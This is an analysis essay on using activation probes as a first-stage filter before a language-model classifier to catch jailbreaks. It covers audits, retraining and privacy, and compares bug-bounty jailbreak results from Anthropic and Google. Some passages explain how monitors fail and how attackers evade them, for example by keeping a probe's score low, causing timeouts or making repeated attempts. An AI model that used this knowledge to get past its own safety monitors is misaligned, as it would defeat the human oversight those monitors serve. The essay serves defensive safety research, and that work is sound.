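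NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI sends frontier training runs and internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, straight to a language-model reviewer, bypassing the probes because of their "sensitivity". That could mean that the probes flag too much of this activity to be a useful filter, or that they miss too much.

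### Delay

A probe adds almost no delay, because it only computes a weighted sum after the model processes each token. The second stage is slower. Suppose the model writes 50 tokens a second and the second stage takes one second. If the software holds back the response in the meantime, 5.5% of exchanges pause for a second. If it keeps sending text, someone receiving dangerous instructions gets another 50 tokens of them, enough for a list of quantities.

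The second stage of a cascade needs more computation in long conversations because it starts late and first has to process everything written so far. A classifier that follows every response from the start can cache its earlier computation and process only the new tokens, which is how Cunningham, Wei and colleagues kept the compute for their single exchange classifier manageable.

Caching can also make a probe lose track of earlier turns. Chat services often store part of the monitored model's computation to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation at every turn. The cache normally holds only the intermediate results needed to process later tokens, not the activations a probe needs. The software therefore has to save the probe's running score between turns. With an exponential moving average, this means saving one number, plus the highest value so far if the rule uses it.

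OpenAI can tolerate far longer delays in monitoring its agents. Help Net Security reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A chatbot developer can't wait that long, because the user has usually read the answer by then.

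### Faults in the surrounding software

During development and red-teaming, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs can work as jailbreaks. They don't describe the bugs, but they recommend testing the whole system in every environment where it runs, since even a perfect classifier is useless if the software around it is misconfigured.

Faults in a deployed probe are easy to overlook. If the software supplies activations from the wrong layer, or some servers still have the previous probe's weights, the probe still returns a score between 0 and 1 and no error message appears. A simple safeguard is to send a fixed set of harmful and harmless exchanges through the live system every hour and compare their scores with those from training. This would also catch subtler changes. For instance, a developer may store the monitored model's weights at lower precision to save memory,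 which slightly alters every activation.

The developer also has to decide what to do when the second stage doesn't return a result. If it times out on 1% of escalated exchanges, refusing them all would add 0.055 percentage points to the refusal rate, more than doubling Anthropic's 0.05%. Allowing them all would let through 1% of escalated attacks, or more if attackers learned how to cause timeouts. It is probably better to use the probe's score alone for these cases, with the higher threshold of a standalone probe.

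### A new model needs a new probe

A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so a new model generally needs a new probe. The new model may have more layers or wider activation vectors, and even a model of the same size will generally represent the same idea with different numbers. A language-model classifier reads text, so it can guard a new model without any change. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran their main probe experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, but the production probe uses activations from Sonnet 4.5, the model it guards. A small update to an existing model changes the activations less, so the old probe may still work, but the developer has to test it.

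The teacher's labels remain usable with a new model because they describe the text of the exchanges. The developer can run the stored exchanges through the new model, collect its activations and retrain the probe. For 70,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens each, the model has to process 70 million tokens. A service with a million such exchanges a day processes that many tokens in under two hours, so compute isn't the main obstacle.

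The old text may no longer represent the traffic. The new model may write longer answers or use tools that the old one didn't have. It may also succeed where the old model failed. If the old model answered a request for a computer virus with vague generalities, the teacher would have correctly labelled the exchange harmless, but the new model might answer the same prompt with working code. A developer who monitors whole exchanges should therefore have the new model answer at least some of the old prompts and send the new exchanges to the teacher for labelling.

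This work grows with the number of probes. Six cybersecurity probes need six sets of weights and six thresholds for every model. If each probe escalates 1% of traffic, together they escalate from 1% to 6%, depending on how much their escalations overlap.

### Thresholds drift as users change

Changes in what users ask about can change the probe's escalation rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose 2% of traffic is about biology, and the probe escalates half of that and about 4.6% of everything else, so it escalates 5.5% of traffic overall. If a new school term doubles the share of biology questions, the overall rate rises to about 6.4%. The second stage then costs about 17% more to run, although the number of attacks hasn't changed.

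The developer could raise the threshold until the escalation rate returns to 5.5%, but the probe would then miss more attacks on every subject. Adjusting the threshold automatically is even riskier, because a real wave of attacks would also raise the escalation rate, and the software would respond by escalating a smaller share of suspicious exchanges. It seems safer to keep a threshold that catches a chosen share of known attacks, and to look at what people are asking when the escalation rate changes.

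Developers also update what their classifiers detect. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its rules on cybersecurity, then expanded its probes to cover high-risk behaviour it had found in those accounts. Banned accounts are useful because one detected exchange can lead reviewers to others that the probe missed. But they are a biased sample, since they exclude users whom no safeguard caught.

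### Why escalated cases make poor training data on their own

If the probe scores an attack too low, the second stage never receives it and the escalation rate is unaffected. This becomes a serious problem when the developer retrains the probe on live traffic, because the cheapest new labels are the second stage's verdicts on escalated exchanges, which the developer has already paid for. At Anthropic's rates, 10 million exchanges would supply 550,000 of these labels, including about 5,000 flags.

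The labels help train the probe to stop escalating harmless requests. But the only attacks they cover are ones the probe already escalated, so it gets no examples of the attacks it missed. Retraining on a set made up almost entirely of false alarms also tends to lower the probe's scores. The escalation rate and running cost then fall, which looks like an improvement even if more attacks are passing below the threshold. The developer can't detect those misses from the same data, because every attack in it was escalated and the probe's recall on it is necessarily 100%.

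Whether an exchange gets a label depends only on the probe's score, which depends only on the activations. Selection therefore doesn't change the harmful share among escalated exchanges with the same activations, so the probe can learn the right scores for them. It has no labels for exchanges below the threshold and must extrapolate their scores.

Labelling everything below the threshold "harmless" doesn't solve the problem, because the few wrong labels would be on the harmful inputs the probe missed, and training on them would reinforce those mistakes.

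### Random audits

Operators can estimate how many attacks the probe misses by sending the teacher a random sample of the exchanges it clears. If the probe clears 9.45 million of 10 million exchanges, a 5% sample contains 472,500. Each sampled exchange represents 20 cleared ones, so if 10 in the sample prove harmful, the estimate is 200 missed attacks.

That estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 10 cases. Rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of finding exactly $k$ cases when the expected number is $\lambda$ is

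$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

The lower end of the 95% interval is about 4.8, the $\lambda$ at which there is a 2.5% chance of seeing 10 or more cases. The upper end is about 18.4, the $\lambda$ at which there is a 2.5% chance of seeing 10 or fewer. Multiplying both by 20 gives a range of roughly 100 to 370 misses.

With this number, the developer can estimate the probe's recall on live traffic. If the escalated exchanges include 800 attacks, the probe caught 800 out of about 1,000, or 80%. Because the number of misses is uncertain, the true recall could be between about 68% and 89%. If the sample contained no harmful exchanges, the probe could still have missed some, but probably fewer than about 60.

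An audit of this size is expensive because it adds 472,500 calls to the 550,000 that the cascade already makes. If the teacher costs as much per call as the second stage, the saving over running the teacher on everything falls from about 18-fold to under 10-fold. The audit can run overnight on idle machines, since no user is waiting for the results. A developer can also take a smaller sample and combine the results over several months, though they may be less clear if the traffic changes during that time.

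People have to check the teacher's flags before multiplying the count by 20 to estimate total misses. At the 0.1% false positive rate used earlier, there would be about 472 false flags alongside the 10 real cases, raising the estimate from 200 misses to about 9,600. Reviewing all the flags takes about 16 hours at two minutes each. This review can't find attacks that the teacher doesn't recognise, so it helps to have people or a different classifier read a small part of the sample too.

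Sampling more heavily just below the threshold makes better use of the same budget. Suppose 150 of the 200 misses are among the 450,000 cleared exchanges with the highest scores.

| | Same rate everywhere | More sampling near the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share audited, top 450,000 | 5% | 50% |
| Share audited, other 9 million | 5% | 2.75% |
| Exchanges audited | 472,500 | 472,500 |
| Misses found, on average | 10 | about 76 |
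| Standard deviation of the estimated total | about 62 | about 44 |

The developer has to weight each case by the inverse of its chance of being sampled, so a miss from the top group counts as 2 and a miss from the rest as about 36. The second plan finds over seven times as many misses to add to the training set, and its estimate is more precise. It would do worse if most of the misses had very low scores, as they might with a kind of attack that the probe doesn't recognise. The lower group therefore still needs a reasonable share of the budget.

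NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI already audits its probes by sending a random 5% of the activity they don't flag for further review, to find suspicious behaviour they missed.

The misses an audit finds are also the most useful examples for retraining the probe. Ten is a small number, but McKenzie and colleagues clearly improved their probes with small numbers of examples from the right setting. The developer should keep some of the audited exchanges out of training to test whether the new probe catches more.

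Other safeguards can also find attacks that the probe misses. Anthropic lists offline monitoring as an additional layer alongside the classifiers for its Fable models, and notes that the classifiers may change in response to feedback and their real-world behavior. Offline monitoring can examine a whole account over several weeks, but unlike a random sample, it doesn't provide an estimate of how many attacks remain undetected.

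### Privacy

Retraining and auditing both use people's conversations, which a developer may have promised to delete or not to train on. This conflict is greatest when the model changes, because the developer can reuse the teacher's old labels only if it still has the text to run through the new model. Saved activations can't replace the text because they came from the old model. They may also reveal parts of the conversation, so they need the same protection as the text.

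Measuring the probe requires less data than training it. The software can send a sampled exchange to the teacher as soon as the response ends, then store the teacher's verdict and the probe's score without the text. These records are enough to count escalations and the teacher's flags. Human reviewers need the text, but only for the few hundred exchanges that the teacher flagged.

Kramár and colleagues removed personal information from the user traffic in their training data. This protects users, but if the software replaces names with a placeholder only in harmless traffic and not in the attacks written by experts, the probe can learn to treat the placeholder as a sign of harmless text. Applying the same replacement to the attacks avoids this.

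Goodfire relied on synthetic messages for its Rakuten probes, and a developer can also create them from the results of an audit. Reviewers read the missed attacks, describe what they have in common, and have a language model write new examples of the same kind, along with harmless ones that resemble them. The developer can then delete the originals and keep the synthetic versions for every later model. The synthetic versions will probably lose some of the detail that made the real attacks hard to detect, so reviewers have to check in the next audit whether the retrained probe catches attacks of that kind.

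## Does a cheap first stage make the whole system easier to defeat?

In Anthropic's production cascade, only about 5.5% of traffic reaches the second-stage classifier. An attack that the probe doesn't flag therefore gets through, however good the second stage is. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that some cascades performed slightly better on a fixed test set than their second stage alone. They warned that this improvement might not hold against attackers who adapt, if it is easier to find attacks that don't trigger the first stage.

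### Why a good average may not protect against attackers

A fixed test set counts each attack once, but an attacker can keep trying and then reuse whatever works. Suppose a probe fails to escalate 1% of the attacks in a test set, which lowers the cascade's recall by at most one percentage point. If each new attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the probe, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of getting past it at least once. If the probe misses 2%, 150 attempts give the same chance. Real attempts aren't independent, but the example shows why Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think that even a small loss of quality in the first stage could help attackers a lot.

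If the second stage decides alone and its threshold stays the same, adding a probe can't make the system harder to defeat. Making the second stage stricter only helps with exchanges that reach it.

*When Efficiency Backfires* (2026), a study of attacks on cascades of language models, argues that a cascade is generally more vulnerable than its strongest model. The argument depends on the weaker models making more mistakes on the inputs they handle than the strongest model would have made. That isn't always true on fixed test sets, but it is more likely under attack, because attackers look for inputs that the weaker models get wrong.

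### Why a probe may be hard to fool

Anthropic argues that manipulating a model's internal representations is much harder than tricking the model into a bad final output. Its announcement of the 2026 system gives no measurements to support this, but one plausible reason is that the probe reads activations from the model that answers the request. To give a useful answer, that model has to infer what the attacker wants, and the activations reflect this. A separate classifier is often a smaller model, so it may misinterpret a disguised request that the larger model interprets correctly.

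Heavier disguises also make the answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, using two disguises similar to ones that had beaten Anthropic's older classifiers. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and to 32.3% with the other. Guessing would give about 25%. The researchers worry about the difference between the two results because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces the model's ability less.

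Even if the model understands a request, its activations may not represent the request as harmful in a way that a linear probe can detect. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that probes might be easier to defeat than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because probes are integrated into the model being attacked. A prompt that changes the model's behaviour also changes the probe's input. The people who wrote the attacks in the researchers' test set had no access to the probes and didn't know about them.

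The probe and the text classifier tend to make different mistakes, so their combined score may still catch an attacker who fools the text classifier. But the text classifier runs only when the probe's score is high enough, so an attacker who keeps that score low doesn't have to fool the text classifier.

The low escalation threshold makes the first stage harder to evade. An attack has to score below roughly the top 5.5% of ordinary traffic to avoid escalation in the production system, compared with the top 0.1% for a standalone probe. How much protection this adds depends on how far attackers can lower the probe's score without ruining the answer, and Anthropic hasn't published a measurement of that.

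*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports a small test of this kind on two open models. On a Llama model, the probe caught 65% of attempts tailored to lower its score, and 30% of the attempts still produced a harmful answer. On a Mistral model, the probe caught none of the tailored attempts, though it was built for one narrow type of attack. In another test, the Llama probe stopped every attack but also flagged every comparable harmless text, so it wasn't detecting harm.

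These results show that attackers can defeat some probes by targeting them directly. They are weaker evidence that the same attacks would defeat Anthropic's probe, which uses every layer. The Llama probe used layer 1, where the model has done very little processing, so it had little of the advantage that Anthropic claims for internal representations.

### Anthropic's red-teaming results

The most direct evidence comes from bug bounties, in which Anthropic paid people to attack its systems. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran these bounties on the four systems compared in the previous section. Participants received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the guarded model to answer all of them. Language models graded the answers, as in the probe tests, and an answer counted as a success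 if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards.

A high-risk finding is a method that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. The last column of the table gives 95% Poisson intervals, calculated from the counts as for the audits in the previous section.

| System | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
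| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two language-model classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The cascade that starts with a probe has the lowest rate, but its interval overlaps all the others. One finding is compatible with an expected number anywhere from 0.025 to 5.57. A second finding would have doubled the rate to 0.010, above the rates of both the earlier cascade and the single exchange classifier.

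Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so a direct comparison helps. The oldest and newest systems had 14 findings between them, and the newest received 22% of their combined attempts. If the two were equally hard to defeat, the newest would have had one finding or none about 15% of the time, so the ranking is suggestive at best.

The comparison between the two cascades is even less informative, because they had six findings between them and the newer one received 26% of the attempts. If both had the same rate of findings per attempt, the newer one would have had one finding or none about half the time. The counts therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a probe is a stronger or weaker first stage than a small language model.

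There is better evidence that judging the response in the context of the prompt helps. The three systems that do this had 8 findings in 993,000 attempts, while the older pair of classifiers had 13 in 695,000. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in favour of the newer systems would occur about 4.5% of the time.

These calculations understate the uncertainty because they assume that findings are independent. But one person may submit thousands of related attempts. The newest system's 198,000 attempts took an estimated 1,736 hours, or about one every 32 seconds, so many were probably small variations on each other.

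The researchers also report that the only finding against the newest system took 30 hours, longer than the quickest finding against any other system. This is also weak evidence, because the quickest of 13 findings will usually be quicker than a single finding, even if both systems are equally hard to defeat.

### What changed between the campaigns

The oldest system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Claude Opus 4, and the newest guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues argue that the difference in guarded models matters little for the first two systems, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

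The rules also changed for the two cascades. The researchers replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old questions with their grading lists. They raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paying more for universal jailbreaks and less for methods that worked on fewer questions. Participants no longer had to spend API credits on their attempts.

These changes could bias the comparison in either direction. Better-informed and better-paid participants may find more jailbreaks, which would make the cascades look weaker than they are. Free attempts may lead people to submit more low-effort ones, which would lower the number of findings per attempt. The two cascades are the easiest to compare because both campaigns used the revised rules, but the cascades guarded different models.

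The results also depend on who takes part. Bounty participants found no method that got the earlier cascade to answer all eight questions, but expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. A low count of successful attacks in a bounty therefore doesn't show that a system would withstand the most capable attackers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues thank three outside organisations for testing "various versions" of their system, but they don't report separate results for the version with the probe.

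Settling the question with larger bounties would be expensive. If one system had a rate of 0.0088 per thousand and another had half that, a developer would need about 5 million attempts on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than seven times the number of attempts in the largest of these campaigns.

Running every successful attack through the second stage alone would take far fewer resources. If the second stage flags an attack that the probe cleared, the first stage caused the failure. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues don't report this check for the one finding against their newest system. Checking even a few dozen successful attacks this way, from expert testers as well as bounty participants, would reveal more about the first stage than the overall counts do.

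### Google's conclusion

Kramár and colleagues are more pessimistic than Anthropic. They write that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and cite Nasr and colleagues as arguing that doing so is extremely challenging, if not impossible. They also say their field is "a long way from adversarial robustness", partly because nearly all their classifiers missed more than 1% of known jailbreaks.

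The prompted Gemini models missed more of the known jailbreaks than the selected probe did, so the probe's misses aren't evidence that a probe makes a cascade weaker.

Their "adaptive red teaming" test of narrative attacks is also less adaptive than the name suggests, because Gemini rewrote each request only once, without feedback. The researchers had first built a more complicated version that used feedback to improve its attacks, but it did not do significantly better. People who spend weeks attacking one system might do better than either version, so the miss rates on this set aren't an upper limit.

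Google's conclusion and Anthropic's low counts are compatible because the two companies set different standards for a successful attack. Google counts each harmful request that gets past the classifier. Anthropic counts a method only if it works on at least six of eight questions, so a method that got detailed answers to five would not count as a high-risk finding. The companies also tested different subjects, and Google's probes screen only the prompt.

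Kramár and colleagues suggest combining their methods with measures that apply to users rather than single prompts. These could help against attackers who need many attempts. Bounty participants can keep trying after thousands of refusals, but a developer can suspend an ordinary user's account long before that. Attackers can open new accounts, but suspensions still make a long search harder.

### Independent tests

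Independent testers have continued to break well-defended systems. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (December 2025) described tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which found that safeguards had improved but that every system it tested could still be bypassed in some way. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Neither result isolates the effect of a low-compute first stage.

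Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. The outcomes for this model have the same limitation, because they cover its safeguards as a whole. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes from internal and external tests that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI and other outside testers spent thousands of hours on the models before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Cozypet's *Anthropic Pulls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After a US Government Directive*, a less authoritative source, adds that Anthropic said at launch that UK AISI had made early progress towards one.

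Days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. According to The Decoder, Anthropic understood that the government believed it had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the evidence concerned a narrow jailbreak, not a universal one, and that other companies' models offered the same level of capability. It later restored access to Fable 5 worldwide and published a draft scale for rating jailbreak severity.
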